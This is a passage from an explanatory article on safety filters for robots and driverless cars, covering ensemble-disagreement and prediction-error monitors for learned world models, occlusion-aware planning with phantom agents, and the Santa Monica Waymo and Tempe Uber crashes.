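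The plain filter could even increase failures. When the team replaced the controller with one that imitated 200 recorded safe runs, the failure rate rose from 44% without a filter to 51% with the plain one. UNISafe reduced it to 15%, but left 28% of the runs unfinished. In a version with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, Seo and colleagues observed that the plain filter detected the danger too late and then made abrupt movements that knocked a block down.

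A real robot arm had to pull a block out of a wooden Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 720 trajectories, including 90 failures. The team then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had all brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter, even though that filter had a more cautious threshold, and in 8% with UNISafe.

This is a large difference, but the test could not reveal false alarms. Every replay would have ended in a collapse unless the filter intervened, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Seo and colleagues also let a person steer the arm, and report that UNISafe allowed careful tilting and pulling but stopped erratic movements. This demonstration did not include a count of the harmless actions that the filter blocked. The tower also had the same arrangement throughout, apart from small shifts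 in the blocks.

UNISafe also halts the robot if even the fallback action leads to high disagreement, because the filter then has no trustworthy forecast for any action it might take. In a demonstration, disagreement stayed below the threshold when the target block was a new colour, but larger changes to the scene made the robot stop.

### What the threshold guarantees

The results depend heavily on ε. In the car test with the unseen failure region, raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised from 95% to 43%. Lowering ε by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it recognised from 93% to 85%.

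Seo and colleagues set the threshold, ε, by conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold so that a stated error rate holds for new data of the same kind. For the block task, they used 100 trajectories that the networks had not been trained on. For each trajectory, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stayed below. They took the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as ε.

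The justification is a counting argument. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the other 100, its number is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 96/101 chance, just over 95%, of being among the lowest 96. So for at least 95% of familiar trajectories, no more than one step in twenty will trigger the alarm.

This limits false alarms on familiar data but gives no guarantee about misses, because the calibration used no unfamiliar trajectories. Suppose a programming error made all five networks identical. Their disagreement would be zero everywhere, and so would the calibrated threshold. No step could exceed that threshold, so the alarm could never go off, yet the guarantee on false alarms would still hold.

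Calibrating a monitor to limit misses requires examples of the hazards it might miss. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* uses held-out actions labelled as hazards. The filter gives every action a danger score and refuses those at or above a threshold. With 99 recorded hazards and an accepted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score among them. A new hazard from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. A 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded hazards.

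This bound holds even if the classifier behind the scores is poor, although a poor classifier typically makes the filter reject more safe actions. The bound covers only hazards like the recorded ones, so designers with records of 99 spills can bound the chance that the filter misses the next spill, but not the chance that it misses a fire.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Disagreement can also stay low when the prediction is wrong. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement at different positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone.

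The reason is that every network in the ensemble had learned from drives at normal speed. If the car normally moved 10 cm in a step, all the networks would also predict 10 cm inside the zone, agreeing closely while the real car moved 15 cm. Disagreement between the networks indicates where the training data did not settle how the car would move, but it cannot reveal that the car's motion has changed since training.

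Cao and Bansal also tested ACoFi, a filter that becomes more cautious when its safety estimate conflicts with the target used to train that estimate. The car crashed with this filter too. The estimate and the target came from the same wrong world model, so they could agree even when neither matched the real car.

In a long forecast, disagreement can even fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state-space model, a common type of world model that Seo and colleagues and Cao and Bansal also used. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. From each training run, they chose ten starting states with low disagreement and ten with high. The model then forecast 50 steps without new images, and a simulator carried out the same actions for comparison.

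When forecasts started from unfamiliar states, the networks' disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predicted states drifting, from any starting point, towards regions that the training data covered well, where the networks agree again. In a model that predicted physical quantities such as joint positions directly, a forecast from an unfamiliar state became visibly unstable and the disagreement stayed high, so the alarm would have continued.

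The drift resembles the car's jump from the rectangle to a safe place. It also made the model consistently predict more reward than the simulator gave. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions were also where the controller did well. A safety monitor trained mostly on safe runs could have the same optimistic bias. However, the researchers tested no safety filters, and they describe the visual evidence for the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding.

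UNISafe partly protects against this. Its safety value depends on the worst moment of a predicted path, so a single step with high disagreement makes the whole path count as unsafe, even if the networks agree again afterwards. The protection fails if the forecast diverges from reality gradually, through many small errors that each stay below the threshold.

### Prediction error as an alarm

Cao and Bansal use a signal that comes from the world itself. The prediction error is the distance between the latent state ẑ that the world model predicted and the latent state z that the encoder infers once the new image arrives:

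e = ‖z − ẑ‖

In the slippery zone, this error rose as soon as the car sped up. Cao and Bansal's filter responds by lowering its estimate of safety. It considers all latent states within a radius q of the next predicted state and uses the lowest safety value among them:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

If recent forecasts have been accurate, q is small and V̄ is close to the ordinary safety value. If they have been inaccurate, the filter accounts for a wider range of outcomes and intervenes earlier. In the slippery zone, the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

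The radius adapts while the robot is running. Let α be the share of errors that the designers accept outside the radius. The filter keeps a working value α(t), which starts at α, and updates it after each cycle:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ controls the speed of adaptation. The next radius is roughly the 1 − α(t+1) quantile of all errors so far. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 for their robot arms. One error outside the radius lowers α(t) from 0.20 to 0.16, which moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. Each error inside the radius raises α(t) by 0.01, so four of these offset one error outside it. The large error also raises the percentiles themselves, because it is added to the record of past errors.

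This rule comes with a guarantee that holds however the environment changes. After T cycles, the share of errors outside the radius differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ)

With Cao and Bansal's settings, this bound is 17/T. After one minute at 15 cycles a second, the share of errors outside the radius is therefore within two percentage points of 20%. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole minute, so it would still hold if all the errors in the two seconds before a crash were outside the radius.

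In practice the guarantee is weaker still, because the filter also caps the radius. Without a cap, the search could reach latent states that correspond to nothing physical, and the robot would become too cautious. Cao and Bansal set the cap by conformal calibration on recorded trajectories, and the radius stays at the cap until the filter has gathered some errors of its own. For their real robot arm, they used 30 trajectories and loose tolerances. With these settings, there is at least a 75% probability that the share of errors outside the radius is at most 45% plus the 17/T term. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can break this assumption by making recovery movements absent from the calibration runs, and they offer no formal guarantee of safety.

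### The arm, the vase and the tomato

Cao and Bansal first compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. All the filters used a world model trained on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which failed. Under normal conditions, the prediction-error filter had the fewest failures. Cao and Bansal then disturbed the forecasts, either by changing the length of the world model's time step or by feeding it images two or four steps old.

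Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many runs unfinished. Its disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold and triggered the fallback, and the arm stalled among states the filter flagged as unfamiliar. The prediction-error filter had the highest success rate, but it also left more runs unfinished than before, partly because the ordinary controller had never learned to resume the task after an intervention.

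Which result is better depends on how much is lost by stopping. Cao and Bansal point out that a robot can retry an unfinished run but can't undo a broken vase. By that standard, UNISafe was the safer filter in the disturbed simulation, though it often failed to deliver the globe.

The hardware test was better designed than the Jenga replays because it could reveal false alarms. A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it left intact.

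Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the prediction-error filter still prevented many. The jerk was an unusual action, so the ensemble disagreed about its outcome.

The third condition used images that were ten frames old, a delay of two thirds of a second. Here the best of the other three filters prevented half as many failures as the prediction-error filter. Cao and Bansal suspect that the old images made the world model's predictions wrong but still looked like its training data, so UNISafe's ensemble showed little disagreement. In one run they examined, the disagreement stayed below the threshold. The prediction error was high throughout and rose sharply as the pan tipped, because the arm's commands no longer matched the old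 images.

These replays could not reproduce UNISafe's tendency to stall, because the recorded commands continued regardless of where the arm was. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well each alarm detects a bad forecast than of how the robot would behave if its controller could react. The prediction-error filter took about 40 ms per cycle, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others, which is still fast enough for a robot that makes 15 decisions a second.

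### Too late, or not at all

A prediction error, like an alarm from ModelPlex's model monitor, appears only after events have diverged from the forecast, and Cao and Bansal describe their filter as reactive. In the slippery zone, the car still had room to turn when the error rose. If the zone had begun right at the obstacle, the first large error could have come with the collision. Similarly, if a robot lets go of a glass where its model wrongly predicts a shelf, the glass is already falling when the first prediction error appears.

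Even a prediction error that appears in time helps only if the safety values reflect the hazard. The filter searches for the lowest value near the predicted state, but those values come from the original training. If the training data never showed that the rectangle was dangerous, there may be no low value to find, however large the search radius becomes. In that case, the alarm will signal that the forecasts are poor, but the filter won't intervene.

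The error is also not fully independent of the model. The encoder takes the last prediction as one of its inputs, so a wrong prediction can influence the state used to check it. Anything the encoder leaves out of the latent state cannot affect the error.

Unlike prediction error, ensemble disagreement can give a warning before the robot acts. If the shelf looks unlike anything in the training data, the networks may disagree about what happens when the glass is released, and the robot can keep holding it. But if the shelf looks ordinary and has a loose bracket, all the networks predict that the glass will stand, so neither method gives a warning before the robot lets go.

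## Agents the sensors cannot see

A monitor can model the robot's motion perfectly and still steer it into a person standing behind a van. A simple monitor checks for collisions by comparing the predicted path with a list of objects its sensors have detected. The person behind the van is not on the list, so the monitor treats that space as empty. Alarms for bad forecasts do not help, because a street with parked vans is ordinary enough that every network in an ensemble makes a similar prediction, and the forecast of a clear road matches every image until somebody steps out.

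Engineers call a blocked sensor view an occlusion. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions in which another vehicle blocked a driverless Waymo car's view. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in October 2023 and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, an SUV waiting in the next lane hid a left-turning vehicle in April 2024. The injuries were minor. Apple's 2023 report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles described 11 times a safety driver had to take over a test car because something blocked the sensors' view.

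Faster sensors would not be enough. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fault also depends on how the robot moves and how hard it can brake. Suppose the cart from the earlier sections passes the end of a shelf at 2 m/s, and someone walks out from behind it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that factories commonly assume. If there is half a metre between them, they collide after about 0.3 s. Even if the sensors detect the person instantly, the cart needs a second to stop, so it is still moving at about 1.4 m/s when they collide.

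### Treating hidden space as occupied

A monitor can account for hidden agents by assuming that they could be anywhere its sensors cannot see. It first marks the unobserved region, which *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines as every part of the map that is neither visible nor occupied by an object. It then places phantom agents, which are hypothetical people or vehicles, at the edge of this region. The edge is enough because an equally fast agent further inside would arrive later.

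Next, the monitor works out everywhere the phantoms could get to. If they can move in any direction at a top speed v̄, then after s seconds they may be anywhere within a distance

R(s) = v̄ × s + r

of the hidden region. The constant r allows for the size of the robot and the other agent, and for errors in the measured positions. Finally, as in model-predictive shielding, the monitor simulates the fallback action, and checks that at every moment s the robot would be outside the area the phantoms could have reached by then.

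For the cart, let the corner of the shelf be 1 m to the side of the cart's path, and let r be 0.5 m. At 2 m/s, the cart takes 1 s and 1 m to stop, and by then the phantom's reach has grown to 2.1 m. The cart must therefore stop at least 2.1 m from the corner, so it must start braking about 2.85 m before it draws level with the corner. A slower cart stops sooner and gives the phantom less time to move, so the monitor can then let the cart roll past the corner at up to 0.625 m/s. A monitor that checks only detected objects would let the cart pass at full speed.

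The area a phantom could reach keeps growing after the cart has stopped and soon includes the cart itself. This would eventually happen wherever the cart stopped, so designers often count a stationary vehicle as safe. Nyberg and colleagues check for a collision at the moment the vehicle stops. Kim and colleagues instead require the fallback to end in a region from which the robot can keep avoiding the phantoms. In their simulations, the fallback moves the robot away from the hidden area, and the robot is as fast as the phantoms.

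OcclusionCBF applies the test as a control barrier function. To keep the calculation fast, it encloses each hidden region in a polygon and moves every side outwards at the phantoms' top speed. This overstates the danger at the corners. If the sides of a square move out by 1 m, its corners move out by 1.41 m, further than any phantom could have gone.

The guarantee works like the one for filters with hand-written models, but it also requires the robot to pass the test again with each new sensor view. A moving obstacle can suddenly hide a patch of floor right beside the robot. If the monitor then assumes that the patch could be full of people, the robot may fail the test because of the obstacle's movement rather than its own.

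### Remembering what the sensors have seen

If the floor beside the robot was visible and empty a moment ago, nobody can be standing in the middle of it now. Nyberg and colleagues use this by updating the hidden set from one view to the next:

new hidden set = all the places that agents could have reached since the last view − all the places now in view

Suppose a car can see 20 m of empty pavement when a bus blocks the view. A monitor without memory must assume that a child could be anywhere along the 20 m. But a child running at 3 m/s could get at most 3 m in from either end in one second, so a monitor that remembers the empty pavement can still rule out the middle 14 m. After about 3.3 s, a child could be anywhere along the stretch. If the bus moves on before then, the monitor rules out any pavement it can now see is empty and repeats the process from there.

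The same reasoning can rule out speeds. If the car has watched the exit of a 10 m alley for two seconds and nobody has come out, then nobody was running towards the exit at more than 5 m/s for the whole two seconds. Nyberg and colleagues cite earlier work that limits the speeds of hidden traffic, but track only positions in their own tests.

Memory also makes the guarantee more robust. If the assumed speeds are right, the new hidden set contains only places that the previous forecast already included, so a fallback that was safe under that forecast is still safe after the new view arrives.

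A planner can even take into account what its sensors will be able to see later. Nyberg and colleagues' planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps a branch only if it meets two conditions. The branch must avoid collisions if events unfold as expected and nobody emerges, and there must be a fallback from its end that avoids hidden traffic whatever that traffic does. The planner then picks the remaining branch that would be best if nobody appeared.

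### What the methods assume and what they achieve

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) also plan ahead for hidden traffic in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, but they use the phantoms to set a speed limit. The four recent methods differ most in which road users they assume are in the hidden space.

| Method | Hidden agents | What it limits | Main tests |
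|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Anything below a known top speed, in any direction | All collisions with such agents | 600 simulated courses; two small robots at a blind crossing |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Rule-following traffic with bounded speed and acceleration | All collisions with such traffic | One simulated lane over a crest |
| Zheng and colleagues | Vehicles that keep to their lanes, at a constant speed of up to 10 m/s | A risk score | One simulated junction; a 1:10-scale robot car |
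| Wang and colleagues | Pedestrians who appear at random times | The probability of a collision | A simulated crossing, 50 runs per setting |

Nyberg and colleagues' test shows most clearly what a monitor can and cannot add to a planner that ignores hidden traffic. A car approached a crest at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s. Its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m, and there could be a stationary car on the other side. The planner alone kept its speed and could not stop in time. When the researchers added a safety filter, the car behaved the same for two seconds, and then the filter braked as hard as it could, whether or not there was a car ahead. If the road was clear, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The tree planner slowed down early, so it could still stop for the hidden car and the filter never had to intervene.

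The settings give the car a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², a delay of 0.2 s and a 15 m view at the crest, so it can stop within its view only if it is travelling at about 11.3 m/s or less. The early planner has to keep to the same limit as the filter, so its advantage is a smoother ride. This still matters for safety, because braking hard when the road ahead is empty could lead to rear-end collisions.

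Kim and colleagues ran the largest test. A simulated robot had to cross a 30 m square three times among moving obstacles that hid one another. The team generated 100 random courses for each of two robot types at three levels of crowding. Among the methods that enforced all their safety conditions, OcclusionCBF had the highest success rate at every level. In the densest crowds, it completed 86% of courses with a robot that steered like a wheeled vehicle and 70% with one that had to brake gradually.

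The method has a proof of safety but still had a 30% failure rate, which counts runs in which the filter found no permissible command as well as collisions. The proof assumes that the robot passes the test again after every new view. It also assumes that the filter checks every instant of the fallback, but the program checks only a sample of instants. When the team relaxed the condition on how the fallback must end, the gradually braking robot did better in dense crowds, but the proof no longer applied.

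In Kim and colleagues' tests, OcclusionCBF needed less than 5 ms per update, while Zheng and colleagues' planner took 77 to 89 ms. Zheng and colleagues designed their planner for traffic in lanes, but the obstacles in these tests could come from any direction, so the planner's lower success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform at a road junction.

The hardware test imitated an accident in which a bus hid an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. One small wheeled robot drove towards a crossing while a wall hid another approaching from the side. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the first robot reacted too late and collided. With OcclusionCBF, it steered away from the hidden area before the other robot came into view, and reached its goal. Kim and colleagues give no number of trials, so the test shows that the method runs on a real robot but not how often it works.

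Zheng and colleagues accept some risk in exchange for speed. Their planner calculates a risk score that rises with the length of the hidden stretch of road, and lowers the speed limit as the score rises. It keeps two plans, an efficient one that tolerates more risk and a cautious fallback. Under the simulation's thresholds, for example, a risk score of 30 would cap the efficient plan at 5 m/s and the fallback at 3.5 m/s if the speed limits ranged from 8 down to 2 m/s. Both plans share their first half second, so the car can delay choosing between them until it has seen more.

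In a simulated junction, the planner got the car across in 12.5 s, while two other planners slowed almost to a standstill and took 16.4 and 17.9 s. Without its allowance for hidden traffic, the same planner had a collision. The robot car slowed from about 0.5 to 0.28 m/s at a blind corner and then sped up again. A motion-capture system supplied its position and those of the other robots, so the test did not include errors in perception. The risk score ranks hidden stretches by danger but isn't a probability of collision, so it can't be used to work out how many accidents a given threshold would permit.

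Wang and colleagues do limit a probability. They argue that a rule demanding certainty may leave a car unable to move until it can see the whole hidden area. Their method simulates many runs from each combination of position and speed, with pedestrians appearing at random, and records the share Ψ that end without a collision. The filter then requires

rate of change of Ψ ≥ −0.2 × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where ε is the accepted probability of a collision. This is the barrier-function condition with a probability in place of a distance. If ε is 0.1 and Ψ is 0.95, the car may let Ψ fall by at most 0.01 per second. If Ψ has dropped to 0.88, the car must act so that it rises by at least 0.004 per second.

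In the simulations, pedestrians came out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s. Starting 60 m away, the car got through in 11.2 s with no collisions in 50 runs. A controller that braked whenever there was any risk took 22.6 s and had one collision. From 120 m, with ε set to 0.05, Wang and colleagues' car avoided a collision in 49 of 50 runs. That fits the target but does not confirm it, because the true collision rate could still be as high as 9% at 95% confidence.

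OA-MPC, an older worst-case planner, had collisions in up to 18% of runs despite its guarantee and a correct assumption about the pedestrians' top speed. Wang and colleagues attribute some of these collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's own motion.

### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out on the far side of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph. It braked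 but hit her near its right headlight, which suggests that she had almost crossed in front of it. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

Early reports put the girl behind a double-parked SUV. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave the same description in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its own inquiry on 28 January. The NTSB's version is probably more accurate because it draws on video from the car and a school camera. The difference matters little for a monitor, because a tall vehicle hid the child in both versions.

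In a statement quoted in School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*, Waymo said that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company added that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports that this figure comes from a peer-reviewed model. If both figures are right, the car's quick reaction meant that it hit her with less than a fifth of the energy of the 14 mph impact.

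But the comparison gives the human driver the same starting speed, so it doesn't show whether an attentive driver would have been doing 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The inquiry will examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution, how it is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits and what it did after the impact. Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) calls this the second recent inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave near children. The other began after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus.

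A slightly slower car could have stopped before the point of impact. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Between 17 and 6 mph it falls by 253, the square of 15.9, so the same braking over that distance would have stopped a car that started at 15 mph. This is rough arithmetic on Waymo's own figures, and it ignores the girl's movement.

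The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably exceeding 15 mph in that zone moments earlier. The NTSB has not found this, and the published figures do not prove it. The car had just turned a corner, and a gentle acceleration of about 1 m/s² could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph after it left the zone.

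The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account on 3 March 2026, and it said it intended to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA's notice opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles and contains no findings.

### How slow is slow enough

A simple example with invented numbers, not a reconstruction of the Santa Monica crash, shows why this question is hard. A child runs out from behind a parked car at 3 m/s. An approaching car's sensors first detect her when she is 1.5 m from its path, which she reaches 0.5 s later. The car takes 0.2 s to react, leaving 0.3 s for braking. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², it loses 2.1 m/s in that time. It will have stopped by the time she reaches its path only if it was travelling at 2.1 m/s or less, a brisk walking pace for an adult.

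In general, the highest speed at which the car is certain to have stopped is

v = b × (d/u − t)

where b is the braking, d the child's distance from the path, u her speed and t the reaction time. The table shows what happens at higher speeds.

| Speed of the car | Speed when the child reaches its path | Time to drive past 1 km of parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 m/s (4.7 mph) | 0 | 7.9 minutes |
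| 4.8 m/s (10.7 mph) | 2.7 m/s (6 mph) | 3.5 minutes |
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 5.5 m/s (12.3 mph) | 2.2 minutes |
| 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 9.1 m/s (20.3 mph) | 1.5 minutes |

Even the first row guarantees only that the car will be stationary if the child runs into it. It is also much stricter than most encounters require. At 7.6 m/s, the front of the car hits the child only if she runs out between about 3.5 and 5.6 m ahead of it. If she runs out further ahead, the car stops in time, and if closer, she reaches the side of the car instead. But along a row of parked cars, there could be a phantom at every gap, and the monitor has to assume the worst-placed one.

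Nobody could follow the strict rule on an ordinary street, so designers need a weaker aim there. One option is to limit the speed at impact. If designers accept an impact at 6 mph, the car may drive at 10.7 mph, more than twice the speed the strict rule allows. The limit has a clear meaning, and designers can base it on what is known about injuries. But it means accepting in advance that the car may hit a child, which a company may be reluctant to put in writing.

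Another option is to limit the probability of a collision, as Wang and colleagues do. This allows higher speeds on roads where people rarely step out, but somebody has to estimate how likely they are to do so. A citywide average would be far too low outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. Purely worst-case methods have a related weakness because they consider only where a child could be, not how likely it is that one is there. They require the same speed past the same parked cars at drop-off time and at three in the morning. A crossing guard and a queue of parents' cars are strong evidence that children are nearby, but neither kind of method uses it unless the designers build it in.

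The car can also keep further away from the parked cars. If it moves over by 1 m, the child has 2.5 m to run and the safe speed rises from 2.1 to 4.4 m/s. OcclusionCBF does this by steering away from hidden areas. Zheng and colleagues prefer to change only the speed, because experienced drivers usually keep to their path at a junction. On a narrow street with oncoming traffic, there may be no room to move over.

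These numbers depend heavily on the phantom child's assumed speed. The car can travel at 9.1 m/s and still stop in time if the child moves at 1 m/s, as the pedestrians did in Wang and colleagues' simulations, but at only 0.7 m/s if the child moves at 5 m/s. A designer who finds the safe speed too low can raise it by assuming slower children, but the theorem will then hold only for children who move no faster than assumed.

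### Who is missing from the phantoms

The guarantee holds only if hidden agents move no faster than the assumed top speed. Kim and colleagues used 1 m/s in their simulations, which is slower than a normal walk. A cyclist who rides off the pavement at 6 m/s covers the 1.5 m in the example in a quarter of a second, and the car could stop in that time only if it were travelling at 0.35 m/s or less.

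Some hidden agents move in ways that the phantoms cannot. In Nyberg and colleagues' test, hidden vehicles can only stand still or drive in the same direction as the car, so the guarantee does not cover a driver coming over the crest on the wrong side of the road. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their phantoms must stay in their lanes, which makes the method unreliable for pedestrians such as the girl in Santa Monica, who crossed in the middle of a block through a gap between two cars.

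A monitor can miss small agents in areas it marks as visible. If it maps hidden regions in two dimensions, it may mark the ground behind a low wall as visible because a roof sensor can see over the wall. A child crouching there is then neither detected nor represented by a phantom. The same is true of someone directly beneath the car, like the pedestrian in the 2023 Cruise accident in San Francisco. A detector can also miss a person in plain view. Nyberg and colleagues assume that this never happens, and suggest that future versions could treat a margin around the edge of the visible area as hidden. This would help with errors near the edge, but not when the detector misses someone farther inside the visible area.

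People can also come out of objects that the monitor has already accounted for. Wang and colleagues' definition excludes occupied space from the hidden region, so a monitor using it places no phantoms inside parked cars. Remembering earlier views can make this worse. If the sensors have just seen that the pavement beside a queue of cars is empty, the monitor calculates that nobody can reach the middle of that stretch for several seconds, but a passenger can be there as soon as a door opens. Designers could place a phantom at every car door, but the vehicle would then slow down for every parked car in the city. They could instead place phantoms only at cars that have just stopped near a school, but the monitor would then need to represent doors, passengers and schools, which are missing from a map of free, occupied and hidden space.

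## Hazards that the monitor's state leaves out

A monitor that places phantom agents behind a van has a variable for a hidden person's position, so it can plan for the worst value even if it can't detect whether anyone is there. It can't do this for a quantity that its state leaves out. Suppose the loose crate on the cart from the earlier sections slides off if the cart brakes harder than 1.5 m/s². The monitor, which has no variable for the crate, brakes at 2 m/s² and stops the cart 0.2 m from the wall as planned, but the crate falls off the front. A check for prediction errors would not have raised an alarm, because the cart moved as the dynamics model predicted.

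The problem becomes easy once the designers add a variable for the crate. The monitor then brakes at no more than 1.5 m/s² and starts 1.53 m from the wall instead of 1.2 m. If the designers don't know how well the crate grips, the monitor can plan for poor grip and brake even earlier, giving up some speed. But it does nothing to protect the crate if the variable is missing. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* calls the uncertain value a known unknown and the missing variable an unknown unknown.

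### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one operator at the wheel. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Nothing blocked the view and the system reported no sensor faults, but it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

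The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow the lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that a pedestrian would cross there, but only from her measured speed and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

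The system never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, as though a new object had appeared. The table shows the resulting predictions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
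| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Just after most of these changes of class, the software had only one position for her and no speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same class a little longer, it predicted that she would follow the lane like traffic. Neither prediction allowed for her walking across the lanes, as she was doing.

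Her earlier positions and the time between them would have been enough to show this, whatever her class. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, the car's laser scanner had been detecting her for a full second. Someone who walks 1.4 m sideways in one second will be 3.5 m further across two and a half seconds later, which is about the width of a lane.

Braking could have started well after that and still stopped the car in time. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. Even with the software's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, it needed only about 42 m to stop. By the time the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 m away.

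The software then held back the brakes for one more second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to take over. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. After the delay, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

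The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The missing goal was therefore one of several failures, and correcting any one of them might have changed the outcome.

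People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed in the middle of a block. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and their training covered such crossings. But nobody had added this knowledge to the part of the software that predicted paths.

After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to pedestrians. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying the object. The second change is more general because it should also help with moving objects that the classifier can't identify.

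Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the updated software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software classed the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already knew about, and the update included other changes too. The result shows that Uber had fixed this fault, but it is weak evidence about whatever else the software's description of the world left out.

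### When the camera cannot show the danger

Uber's engineers had written the list of goals, so they could add a missing one. A learned world model has no such list. The numbers in its latent state are unlabelled, so the designers can't tell by reading them whether any represents temperature.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* distinguishes two kinds of gap in these models. In an estimation gap, the sensors don't show whether a failure is happening now. In a prediction gap, the sensors show a failure once it has happened but don't give enough information to predict it. The paper tests an example of each on a real robot arm.

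For the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72 °C, which an infrared camera could measure but an ordinary colour camera could not. The team trained two world models on 180 recordings, one with colour images only and the other with colour and infrared images, and built a safety filter on each. The ordinary controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. The filter with infrared did so in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20.

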